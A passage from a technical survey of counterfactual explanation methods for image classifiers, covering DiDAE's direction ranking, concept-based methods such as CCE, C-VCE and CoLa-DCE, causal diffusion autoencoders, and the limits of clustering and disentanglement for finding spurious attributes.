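z ≈ z̄ + Σ cₖvₖ,

where z̄ is the average code, vₖ is a direction of length one and cₖ is the amount of it in the image. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from a singular value decomposition, which for centred codes gives the same directions as PCA. They can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions and describes each image with only a few of them. To edit an image, DiDAE changes one cₖ and decodes the new code.

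It decides which way to move with the help of P(z) = w·z + b, a linear copy of the classifier. The step that would bring the code exactly to the copy's boundary is

δ* = −P(z)/(w·vₖ).

An earlier version of DiDAE, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, moved twice the distance to the decision boundary, to reverse the score. This goes wrong when a direction has little influence on the score. For example, if the score is roughness plus a tenth of the ink, minus 2, a benign lesion at (0, 0) needs an ink value of 20 to reach the boundary, and the earlier version would have gone to 40. If no real lesion has an ink value above 5, the result is meaningless. DiDAE now moves cₖ to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images. In this example, it would stop at 5, and the decision would not flip.

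The same procedure can pick out the directions that a given classifier uses from a dictionary of thousands:

1. A lasso regression predicts the classifier's preference for one class over the other from the amounts cₖ. Its penalty sets most weights to zero, and the directions with non-zero weights become candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, DiDAE checks whether moving to the limit would cross the linear copy's boundary. If so, it counts a latent flip and decodes the image.
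3. The real classifier judges the decoded image.
4. The encoder checks that the intended amount cₖ moved the right way. If it did and the real classifier changed its decision, DiDAE counts a verified flip.

It then ranks the directions by verified flips.

Bender and colleagues tested the ranking on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, using a dictionary of 6,144 directions learned from CLIP's codes. The classifier used features from another foundation model, DINOv3. They selected its training photographs so that a jet of water became a misleading cue. The water-jet direction came first, with 444 latent flips, 92 of which passed verification. A direction automatically labeled "hertfordshire" had the second-most latent flips, 309, but only four passed. Without decoding and checking the flips, a developer might have spent time on a direction that hardly affected the real classifier.

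The test is easier than finding an unknown fault. The researchers used the dictionary's water-jet direction to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain the right direction. They acknowledge this and call the result a check of the ranking rather than a discovery.

A classifier for railway freight and passenger cars, trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs, gave a more informative result. The direction labelled "bin" ranked first, followed by "tracks" and graffiti. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a spurious attribute of freight cars, but the reliance on tracks had not been reported. The pictures also showed what each direction changed more accurately than the labels did. "Bin" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. "Tracks" produced a view down the middle of a receding railway line, often with no car, and the classifier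 classified the empty track as a freight car.

### Repairing the classifier

Bender and colleagues also use the counterfactuals to repair the classifier. If an edit changes only a spurious attribute, they add the edited image to the training data with its original label and train the classifier further. They measure the result by average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to each combination of class and spurious attribute. They also report Gain, the share of the gap to 100 per cent accuracy that the repair closes. For the fireboat classifier, average group accuracy rose from 95.5 to 98.1 per cent, a Gain of 58.4 per cent.

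For the railway cars, the average accuracy over the four groups rose from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, a Gain of 21.6 per cent. But the test contained only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and one more correct answer among the 28 freight cars would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the improvement. The verified flips are better evidence than the repair that the classifier used the tracks.

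In a separate benchmark, Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with other methods on three classifiers with known biases. The non-adversarial flip rate counts only flips that also work on a separately trained copy of the classifier. DAE is a diffusion autoencoder that moves every image in one direction.

| Task | Method | Non-adversarial flip rate (%) | Diversity | Counterfactuals per second | Gain (%) |
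|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | DAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 0.0 |
| Squares | SCE | 92.1 | 73.3 | 0.02 | 90.6 |
| Squares | DiDAE | 81.9 | 66.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 |
| Blond hair | DAE | 53.6 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Blond hair | SCE | 96.5 | 22.8 | 0.02 | 23.4 |
| Blond hair | DiDAE | 58.9 | 71.8 | 14.3 | 35.5 |
| Tissue samples | DAE | 41.8 | 0.0 | 1.07 | 12.5 |
| Tissue samples | SCE | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 22.2 |
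| Tissue samples | DiDAE | 58.3 | 7.9 | 0.35 | 35.0 |

DiDAE's clearest advantage over SCE is speed, from about 17 times as fast on tissue samples to 2,400 times as fast on squares. It is faster because it needs no search for each image, only one encoding and one decoding for each direction. Its counterfactuals are better only in some cases. On squares, SCE has the higher flip rate, diversity and Gain, and it also flips far more of the blond-hair images. Bender and colleagues put more weight on Gain, because they measure it on real photographs and training on meaningless edits should not improve the classifier. DiDAE has the higher Gain on blond hair, but its lead on tissue samples is uncertain, since its result varied by 10 points between runs and SCE has only one run.

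For blond hair, DiDAE's dictionary came from labelled facial attributes, so its diversity score of 71.8 is not evidence that directions found without labels would work as well.

The comparison also provides little evidence about *Global Counterfactual Directions*. Bender and colleagues did not run that method and used DAE as a proxy, reasoning that both produce one direction per classifier. DAE scores zero for diversity because its two attempts at each image give the same result. The h-directions are meant to provide further counterfactuals, so they might have scored higher.

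### Starting from separate counterfactuals

A method can also find directions after separate searches have produced counterfactuals. In *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024) use the classifier to guide a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from compressed codes instead of full-size images. For each photograph, this produces a trajectory, a series of images leading from the original to a counterfactual. They then look for concepts that recur across the trajectories. Their follow-up, *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering* (2025), uses clustering to find directions for each class.

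This order helps when one gradient blends two modes. In the lesion example, plausible counterfactuals for different benign lesions lead either to (3, 0) or to (0, 3). Clustering the changes would give one direction for roughness and another for ink, whereas the gradient of the score, (1, 1), combines the two. Unlike in DifCluE, the classifier influences every change before the clustering begins. DiDAE also uses the classifier, but it can rank only the directions in its dictionary.

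The trajectories limit what the method can find. For example, a sample of lesions with slightly rough borders would yield few trajectories that add ink. Adversarial changes could also form their own cluster if the same quirk of the classifier affects many images. Generating trajectories for a whole dataset takes time, but a developer needs to do it only once per classifier.

### When the effect depends on the starting image

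Adding the same vector to every code does not always produce the same visible change. Härkönen and colleagues found a direction that added wrinkles to adults' faces but did almost nothing to children's. Directions for make-up had little effect on men. The GAN had apparently learned not to generate combinations that don't occur. If a developer used the wrinkle direction to test an age classifier, unchanged decisions on children's pictures would not show whether the classifier uses wrinkles, because those pictures would have gained almost none.

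A direction can also flip nearly every image while changing different features in different images. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, one g-direction for age changed a woman's skin and the area around her mouth, but mainly affected the upper lip of two men. The researchers found it hard to name any single attribute that it changed in every face. They suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with age, which would explain the changes to the men's upper lips. The direction's flip rate of 96 per cent describes the classifier as a whole, but someone who had seen only the men's images would misunderstand how the direction changes the woman's.

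The same visible change may affect the classifier's decision more in some images than in others. In *Explaining in Style*, the five attributes that most affected the age classifier's decision on one face differed from those with the largest average effect over the dataset. A developer studying the classifier's overall behavior would want the list of average effects, while the person in the photograph would want the list for that image.

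Averaging can also cancel out a strong effect. Suppose ink raises a lesion's malignancy score by 2 on light skin and lowers it by 2 on dark skin, and half the photographs show each skin type. The average effect is zero, so AttFind would rank ink below any attribute with a small but consistent effect. DiDAE might never test ink. If ink were equally common on both skin types, the lasso regression would give it a weight of zero and remove it from the candidates before decoding.

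Bender and colleagues compared judging each counterfactual separately with judging a direction as a whole. In their standard set-up, an unbiased classifier decides for each counterfactual whether the edit changed only a spurious attribute. In a version that needs fewer judgements, a person looks at a collage of before-and-after pairs and gives one verdict for the whole direction. On squares, Gain was about the same, at 80.1 per cent with one verdict per direction and 79.2 per cent with one per image. On blond hair, it fell from 32.7 per cent with one verdict per image to 20.9 per cent with one per direction, which they attribute to directions that separate the attributes less cleanly.

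Far fewer latent flips survived decoding on ImageNet than on faces or squares. Many of the edits that worked recomposed the whole scene instead of adding tracks to it. They suspect that a class such as "freight car" contains many separate kinds of picture, and that a straight path from one class to another may cross codes that match no real photograph. They haven't tested this explanation, but the gap between jagged and inked lesions presents the same difficulty. Directions that work across a whole dataset may be least reliable for the classes with the most varied members.

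## Using concepts named in advance

With most of the methods so far, someone has to look at the finished images to find out what changed, and the change isn't always clear, as with SCE's black outline around a smiling face. The alternative is to choose the concepts first. A dermatologist already thinks in terms of borders, colours and ink, so an explanation in those terms needs little interpretation. Variety is also easier to define, because two counterfactuals for a lesion differ if they change different concepts on the list, regardless of the distance between their latent codes.

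Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, apply this idea to images that a classifier gets wrong. Their method, CCE, uses a library of 170 concepts such as stripes, snow and blurriness, with 100 example images that show each concept and 100 that don't. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using the internal features of the model being explained, and its weights give a concept direction cᵢ. For a misclassified image with features b, CCE minimises

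L(y, t(b + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂,

where t is the remainder of the model, L is the cross-entropy for the correct class y, and wᵢ is the amount of each concept to add. The last two terms keep the list of changes short. Limits on wᵢ stop CCE from adding stripes to an image that already has them, or more stripes than any example contains.

Abid and colleagues trained classifiers with planted biases, for example by showing dogs only in snow, and report that CCE could identify the bias from one misclassified image. But CCE returns concept scores rather than pictures, so a user can't see what "stripes" corresponds to in the classifier. The name alone can mislead, as with DiDAE's "bin" direction, which changed the body of a railway car.

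### A concept layer inside the generator

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, generate the pictures as well. Their method, C-VCE, builds on the concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts and then makes its decision from that list alone. C-VCE puts the list in the middle of a diffusion model's denoising network. At each step:

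1. The first half of the network turns the noisy image code into a set of features.
2. A small classifier predicts the probability of each concept from these features.
3. The user's list c′ replaces the predictions, with "smiling" changed from 0 to 1, for example.
4. The second half of the network uses c′ and the features to predict the noise to remove.

To strengthen the edit, C-VCE also runs the network with its own predicted concepts, written ∅, and combines the two results:

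ε(c′) + w[ε(c′) − ε(∅)].

A larger w exaggerates the difference that the new concept makes. A mask limits this edit to the areas that most affect the concept's predicted probability. Elsewhere, C-VCE removes exactly the noise that separates the current code from the original, which restores those areas.

In a complete concept bottleneck model, the final step determines which concept changes produce a given decision. If it classified a lesion as malignant whenever the lesion had a jagged border or ink, a lesion with neither would have two smallest counterfactuals, one with a jagged border (1, 0) and one with ink (0, 1), and the generator could draw both. C-VCE leaves the choice of concept changes to the user. In the experiments, the target is itself a concept such as "smiling", so the user only has to switch that concept's entry. Oueslati and colleagues don't measure diversity.

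Training C-VCE requires the true value of every concept for each training image, which CelebA's attribute labels provide. On average, C-VCE changed the pixels 31 per cent less than L-DVCE, a comparison method that follows the gradient of an external classifier. A face detector failed on 2.4 per cent of C-VCE's images and 3.8 per cent of L-DVCE's. C-VCE's flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9 per cent compared with 99.8. The flips were judged by a separate classifier that had no part in making them, so the results show that C-VCE can edit a named attribute but don't show that it can explain an existing classifier.

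C-VCE also avoids combinations that are rare in its training data. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, only 1.3 per cent of the images flipped, compared with 74.8 per cent for L-DVCE. They count this as an advantage because the forced beards looked implausible. But rare combinations can be the most informative for someone testing a classifier. If ink nearly always appears beside jagged borders, a smooth lesion with ink would show whether ink alone matters, and C-VCE might not produce that image. A single switch can also change several attributes. Setting "male" to 1 removed make-up as well, because the two are correlated in CelebA.

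### Concepts from the classifier's own features

*CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) takes its concepts from the classifier it explains. It treats each channel in one of the classifier's layers as a concept. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Nobody has to label these concepts in advance, but a person has to work out what each channel means from reference images that *CoLa-DCE* supplies.

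The method first finds the image that looks most similar to the classifier internally but receives a different decision, and uses that decision as the target. It then computes how strongly each channel affects the target class and selects the top k. If g is the part of the classifier up to the chosen layer and h is the rest, the gradient that guides the diffusion model is

(m ⊙ ∇_g h) · ∇ₓg,

where m is 1 for the selected channels and 0 for the others. The edit can therefore follow the classifier only through those k channels. A second mask restricts each channel to the places where its gradient is strong. For a brambling that a classifier had mistaken for a junco, another small bird, the explanation pointed to a missing orange chest and the colour of the head.

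Motzkus and colleagues compared CoLa-DCE with LDCE, the unrestricted method it extends, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Similar targets" means that LDCE chose the target class the same way as CoLa-DCE.

| Classifier | Method | FID | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | LDCE | 55.5 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | LDCE, similar targets | 45.6 | 95.6 |
| VGG16 | CoLa-DCE, 20 channels | 44.4 | 82.1 |
| ResNet18 | LDCE | 55.9 | 84.6 |
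| ResNet18 | LDCE, similar targets | 46.3 | 95.7 |
| ResNet18 | CoLa-DCE, 20 channels | 44.9 | 84.6 |
| ViT | LDCE | 59.5 | 83.3 |
| ViT | LDCE, similar targets | 53.2 | 91.7 |
| ViT | CoLa-DCE, 20 channels | 53.2 | 84.7 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from the choice of target. Restricting the edit to 20 channels leaves fewer features to inspect, but it lowers the flip rate by 7 to 14 points and improves the FID only a little. For VGG16 and ResNet18, it also increases the total pixel change by about 12 per cent, although the aim was a smaller change.

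A user could ask for several counterfactuals by selecting different channels, but Motzkus and colleagues changed the top channels together. They also note that similar features often appear in more than one channel, so two counterfactuals made with different channels might both turn the chest orange.

### When one concept causes another

A list of concepts doesn't say how they depend on one another. Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders*, add this information to a diffusion autoencoder. Their model, CausalDiffAE, represents an image by labelled factors zᵢ, each of which follows

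zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, uᵢ),

where the parents are the factors that directly cause zᵢ, and uᵢ covers everything else that affects it. To make a counterfactual, CausalDiffAE estimates the u values from the image, sets one factor to a new value, recalculates the factors that depend on it and decodes the result. Factors that are not effects of the changed one stay the same.

One of the datasets consists of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause brighter ones:

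brightness = 64 + 191σ(0.5u + 2 × thickness − 5),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With u = 0, increasing the thickness from 2.5 to 3.5 raises the brightness from about 160 to 232. Setting the brightness to 232 directly leaves the thickness at 2.5. An ordinary label-conditioned diffusion model made digits thicker when Komanduri and colleagues asked it for brighter ones, because bright digits in the training data tend to be thick.

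Komanduri and colleagues also compared CausalDiffAE with a similar autoencoder that had labels but no causal links. After changes to thickness, the average error in brightness was 0.50 for CausalDiffAE and 0.79 for the other model. In pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, the error in shadow length after changes to the pendulum's angle was 0.14, compared with 0.55 for the other model. But they supplied the correct causal graph and assumed that no hidden factor affected several variables at once. Simulated data can satisfy these conditions, but people could reasonably disagree about the graph for real lesions or faces.

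An invented example with age shows what the graph adds. Suppose age causes both grey hair and wrinkles, scored from 0 to 10:

grey = age/10 + u₁, wrinkles = age/10 + u₂.

A 40-year-old has a grey score of 3 and a wrinkle score of 5, so u₁ is −1 and u₂ is 1. Classifier A outputs "over 50" if the grey score is above 4, and classifier B does so if the two scores add up to more than 9.

| Change | Grey | Wrinkles | Classifier A | Classifier B |
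|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | No | No |
| Set age to 60 | 5 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Set grey to 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Set age to 60 and keep grey at 3 | 3 | 7 | No | Yes |

The second and third rows end with the same hair, but in the second the person has grown older, while in the third the hair might simply be dyed. The second row is the right answer for someone asking what would happen as they aged, but it explains classifier A poorly because it adds wrinkles that the classifier ignores. Only the last row distinguishes the two classifiers, by blocking one of the effects of age.

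Setting wrinkles to 7 directly would give the same scores as the last row. If age shows only in hair and wrinkles, the two pictures could be identical, and no image classifier could respond to them differently. So how a change was caused can matter to the person in the photograph without revealing anything more about the classifier. CausalDiffAE doesn't include a classifier to explain, so a developer would have to pass its images to one.

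### What the list leaves out

The main objection to named concepts is that they can't reveal a spurious attribute nobody thought to list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using classifiers they had trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. One of the methods they tested was TCAV, which measures how a classifier's output responds to concept directions learned from examples, much like those in CCE.

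When the researchers included the spurious attribute among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they left it out, there was no statistically significant difference between the biased and normal classifiers' scores on the remaining concepts. A user with only a list of medical concepts would therefore not have learned about the tag from TCAV.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who knew about possible spurious signals gave the biased classifier a median rating of 2 with TCAV's explanations and 3 with either of the other two methods. Without that knowledge, the median with TCAV was 3, and no method led participants to reject the biased classifier conclusively.

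This supports the objection but doesn't show that methods without a list do better. Two of the methods in the study, heatmaps and rankings of influential training images, need no named concepts, and they also failed when participants didn't know what to look for. The study didn't include generated counterfactuals. DISSECT did produce surgical markings without a label for them, but its researchers had planted the markings and knew what they were looking at.

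Defenders of named concepts can reply that a person has to interpret unnamed groups too. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), the researchers used a concept dictionary and inspected example images to find the features that controlled cartoons, beach scenes and paintings. Unlabelled images also don't determine a unique set of underlying factors, so a group may have no simple name.

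The reply is correct, but a developer can list ink in advance only if they already suspect it, which is harder than recognising it when it appears in ten counterfactuals. The advantage of counterfactuals is smaller for something like a slight blur, which people may not notice even when looking at it.

### The cost of labels

The amount of human work depends on when people do the labelling and how much of it they have to repeat. C-VCE needs a value for each concept in each labelled training image, so labelling eight concepts for 10,000 lesions would take 80,000 judgements. If someone later suspected that ink mattered, adding it as a concept would take another 10,000 judgements and a new round of training. Building CCE's library from scratch would take up to 34,000 example images, but the library can be reused with many classifiers, and adding a concept takes only 200 images. CoLa-DCE needs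 no labels beforehand, though someone may have to interpret 20 channels for one explanation.

CausalDiffAE needs values for its factors as well as the causal graph. Komanduri and colleagues found that its factors remained well separated on the digits when 80 per cent of the training images had no labels. That experiment had only two factors, so it is weak evidence of how the method would handle a long list of medical concepts.

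Other models can also supply the labels. *Discover and Cure* (2023) builds a broad bank of possible spurious attributes and uses a text-to-image model to draw examples from their names. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a concept layer to a finished generator and trains that layer on generated images. It compares three sources of labels for eight facial concepts: CLIP, which needs only the concepts' names; a second version of CLIP that also uses 128 labelled photographs; and classifiers trained on labelled data. "Successful edits" is the share of images that gained the intended concept, using the better of two editing methods.

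| Source of labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, names only | 67.3 | 29.2 |
| CLIP with 128 labelled images | 76.1 | 38.7 |
| Trained classifiers | 86.0 | 61.7 |

The first 128 labelled images bring a large improvement for little work, but labels obtained with so little effort are still much less reliable than those from trained classifiers. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success ignores unwanted changes, as does the measure in DifCluE's test with merged attributes. Kulkarni and colleagues' concept layer has 40 further numbers for anything not on the list. These help it to reproduce ink or any other unlisted property, but they have no names, so they don't identify that property.

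A developer can also label an attribute after discovering it. If a method that uses no labels suggests that ink matters, 200 example images are enough to add ink to a library like CCE's and test for it in every later version of the classifier. That would take far less work than labelling every possible attribute at the start, but it only works if the first method produces a group that somebody recognises as ink.

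## Whether unlabelled groups match meaningful kinds

The scale of the latent space can affect whether a clustering algorithm produces groups that people recognise. Suppose an autoencoder gives four faces the codes (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), where the first number is the pose (head turned right or left) and the second is the hair colour (dark or blond). If k-means with two clusters splits them by pose, the centres are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each code is 1 away from its centre, and the squared error is 1 per face. If it splits them by hair colour, the centres are (0, 1) and (0, −1), each code is 5 away from its centre, and the squared error is 25 per face. K-means is designed to minimise squared error, so it splits the faces by pose unless it starts with two faces of the same pose as its centres and gets stuck on the hair colour split.

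If the first number is divided by ten, splitting by pose still leaves an error of 1 per face, but splitting by hair colour leaves only 0.25, so k-means now groups the faces by hair colour. The faces are the same, and a decoder that multiplied the first number by ten would draw exactly the same pictures, so which property becomes the "mode" depends here only on the scale of the latent space.

If every coordinate is rescaled to have the same variance, the codes become (±1, ±1). Both splits then leave an error of 1, and which one results depends on the starting centres. With longer codes, the result depends on how many coordinates record each property. If three rescaled coordinates recorded pose and one recorded hair colour, the pose split would leave an error of 1 and the hair split an error of 3. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object to this rescaling for language models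 because the coordinates in which a network stores its activations are arbitrary.

### Different latent spaces for the same images

The problem goes beyond scale. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that images alone can't show which of many possible latent spaces is the disentangled one. Their theorem assumes that the code z has at least two coordinates and that these are statistically independent, so that the density is a product:

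p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d).

There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j.

In other words, changing any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z).

Suppose a decoder g generates images of lesions from a code z, with one coordinate for roughness and another for ink. A second model could use the code ẑ = f(z), where f mixes roughness and ink in every coordinate, and the decoder g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). If ẑ has the same distribution as z, both models generate the same images with the same frequencies. Images alone therefore give no evidence for preferring one model to the other, so any representation learned from them must be entangled with respect to at least one of the models.

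The simplest example of f is a rotation of the standard Gaussian that a VAE uses as its target. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so are

u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as a uniform one. For these, one can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate the resulting vector and convert back.

### Rotations and swirls

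A rotation alone affects methods that use single coordinates. Rotating the four faces by 45 degrees moves (5, 1) to about (2.8, 4.2) and (5, −1) to about (4.2, 2.8). Raising the first number by 1 then changes the pose by 0.7 and the hair colour by 0.7 in the opposite direction. StylEx tests coordinates one at a time, so in this space it would find an attribute that mixes pose and hair colour. DiVE might put pose and hair colour in the same group of coordinates.

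K-means still finds the same groups after the rotation, because it uses only distances and a rotation preserves them. But the rotation can change the groups if the coordinates are then rescaled. Both rotated coordinates have a variance of 13, so rescaling shrinks them equally and the pose split keeps its 25-to-1 advantage, whereas rescaling the unrotated codes produced a tie. With rescaling, the clusters therefore depend on the direction of the axes, as Brzozowski and Chung's objection would suggest.

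A rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the origin can change the clusters without any rescaling. For example, four new codes could lie on a line, with slightly dark and very dark hair at (1, 0) and (3, 0), and slightly blond and very blond hair at (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). K-means separates dark from blond. Rotating each code by 90° × (r − 1), where r is its distance from the origin, leaves the codes at distance 1 in place and turns those at distance 3 by 180°. The very dark face moves to (−3, 0) and the very blond one to (3, 0). K-means then groups slightly dark hair with very blond hair, and slightly blond hair with very dark hair.

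This swirl also leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, since it only moves codes around circles on which they were already evenly spread. A decoder that reversed the swirl would produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a good fit to the data can't rule out the nonsensical clusters.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to every method that uses clusters. DifCluE's diffusion autoencoder has no Gaussian target, so its codes are even less constrained. Its decoder can compensate for a change of scale as well as a swirl. In the L-GMVAE, each class has several Gaussians, so the coordinates are generally not independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for such distributions, but their proof doesn't cover them.

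### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how often existing methods succeed in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven datasets of simple images with known factors, such as shape and orientation. For each combination, they tried six strengths of the term that encourages disentanglement and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. They used the known factors to calculate six disentanglement scores.

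The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, averaged over the datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting. One of the six methods was the β-TCVAE, and Rodríguez and colleagues rely on its good record for DiVE. With most of the methods, a stronger penalty made randomly drawn codes less correlated but made the mean codes, which researchers usually take as the representation, more correlated.

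Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise unlucky runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free measures had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked well on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59.3 per cent of the time, or 54.9 per cent when the scoring metric also changed. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another. All these models were small VAEs with ten coordinates, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a large diffusion autoencoder would fail.

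### How many groups to ask for

The squared error can't show how many clusters to ask for, because extra clusters keep reducing it. For the four faces at the original scale, the error is 26 per face with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. A common alternative is the silhouette score, which for each item is

(b − a)/max(a, b).

Here a is the item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The pose split scores 0.80 at the original scale and −0.19 after the division by ten, while the hair split rises from −0.39 to 0.53. A high silhouette score therefore indicates well-separated groups, but which groups are well separated depends on the scale.

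Some properties vary without gaps. If lesion widths are evenly spread from 0 to 12 millimetres, two clusters meet at 6, and three clusters meet at 4 and 8. The boundary at 6 happens to be close to the quarter-inch threshold that doctors use, but it would move to 10 in a dataset with widths evenly spread from 0 to 20 millimetres. In the extreme case, the codes of a VAE that matched its Gaussian target perfectly would form one round cloud, which k-means could cut in half in any direction with the same error.

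K-means can also prefer an arbitrary cut through common variation to a rare mode that is really there. Suppose 20 of 1,000 malignant lesions have ink at a level of 4 and the others have none, while roughness varies among all of them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Giving the inked lesions their own cluster reduces the total squared error by

(20 × 980/1,000) × 4² ≈ 314.

Splitting the lesions into a rougher and a smoother half reduces the error by about 637, so two clusters don't separate the ink. With three clusters, the ink gets its own group, because separating it and halving the rest reduces the error by about 940, compared with 810 for three bands of roughness. Real codes vary in hundreds of other ways, so isolating the ink could take far more than three clusters. In DifCluE's test with merged attributes, Jain and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking for exactly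 as many clusters as they had planted.

Researchers have looked for label-free measures that could pick out meaningful clusters. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) tried several for finding subclasses in time series and concluded that the task needs a more sophisticated filter, perhaps a combination of measures. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, in which a label-free measure of compactness ranked four methods in nearly the same order as their success at finding known groups. But the method that came first was designed to find compact groups, and a measure that can rank methods may still not identify which of one method's groups are meaningful.

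### Searches for hidden subclasses

Research on hidden subclasses provides a more direct test. It looks for unlabelled groups of images on which a classifier does badly. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters a trained classifier's internal features within each class, then trains a new classifier to do better on the cluster where it performs worst. The clusters gave useful estimates of performance on the worst real subclass, but the paper left open how to choose a representation and a clustering without labels. *Domino* (2022) instead takes its features from a model of images and text, and its clustering also uses the classifier's mistakes. It left open how to find groups with only slightly more errors than usual.

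Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared both methods with k-means on four datasets, each with two known error-prone groups. These were birds on the wrong background (Waterbirds), blond men and women with heavy make-up (CelebA), outdoor cats and indoor dogs (MetaShift), and two rare kinds of digit pair (MNIST-Sum). They matched each known group to the best-fitting discovered group. "Top ten" is the share of the discovered group's ten most typical members that belonged to the known group, and "whole group" is the share of all its members that did.

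| Dataset | k-means: top ten (%) | k-means: whole group (%) | GEORGE: top ten (%) | GEORGE: whole group (%) | Domino: top ten (%) | Domino: whole group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5 | 5 | 34 | 15 | 53 | 5 |
| CelebA | 20 | 20 | 55 | 20 | 61 | 49 |
| MetaShift | 12 | 13 | 64 | 26 | 75 | 58 |
| MNIST-Sum | 5 | 5 | 33 | 23 | 44 | 14 |

K-means barely recovered the known groups. Konforti and colleagues suggest this is because it ignores the classifier's mistakes. Its clusters may well have followed some other real property, as in the example of pose and hair colour, but a developer looking for the known groups would have missed them. The low shares for whole groups are also a problem for counterfactuals. DifCluE derives each direction from all the members of a cluster, so a few good examples at the centre wouldn't be enough to get the direction right.

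These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method. Theirs scored 78 to 100 per cent for the top ten, but it requires named concepts and searches only among misclassified images. They also propose choosing the number of groups by adding more until the training loss barely falls. On MNIST-Sum, this gave between five and ten groups, although they had planted only two. The extra groups may still be useful. In one, the classifier consistently misread a 3 on the right as a 2, a fault that nobody had planted.

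In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Domino that used no class labels and always produced 15 groups. They applied it to medical images, including skin lesions. When they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, one of them a hospital tag, the discovered groups revealed the differences in accuracy that the marks had caused. On unaltered X-rays, some groups had less than 60 per cent accuracy, while most had around 90 per cent. But none of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex and other illnesses, described the groups well.

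The groups of skin lesions matched recorded properties, especially colour and area. Colour is one of the signs that dermatologists look for, so this is some of the best evidence that unlabelled groups can be medically meaningful. However, the measure of agreement counted only the purest matching group for each attribute, so several of the 15 groups could have been mixtures without lowering the score. One group contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, and the classifier was right about only 5 per cent of them. Dividing the lesions by colour or area didn't reveal any failure as severe, so the group was useful even though its recorded properties didn't explain it.

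*Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole approach in medicine. Earlier methods detect variation among patients, but the groups they find may mean nothing to a clinician.

### Dictionaries trained twice

If a dataset contained one natural set of concepts, two training runs of the same method should both find it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on sparse autoencoders, which can supply DiDAE's dictionary of directions (called features in this research). If a second run produced a different dictionary, a developer could get a different list of possible faults in a classifier.

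Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired up the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for the language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, compared with 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

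Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test scored its description 0.87 out of 1. So a clear meaning doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature. The features that responded least often tended to be the least shared, which is a concern for anyone looking for rare faults.

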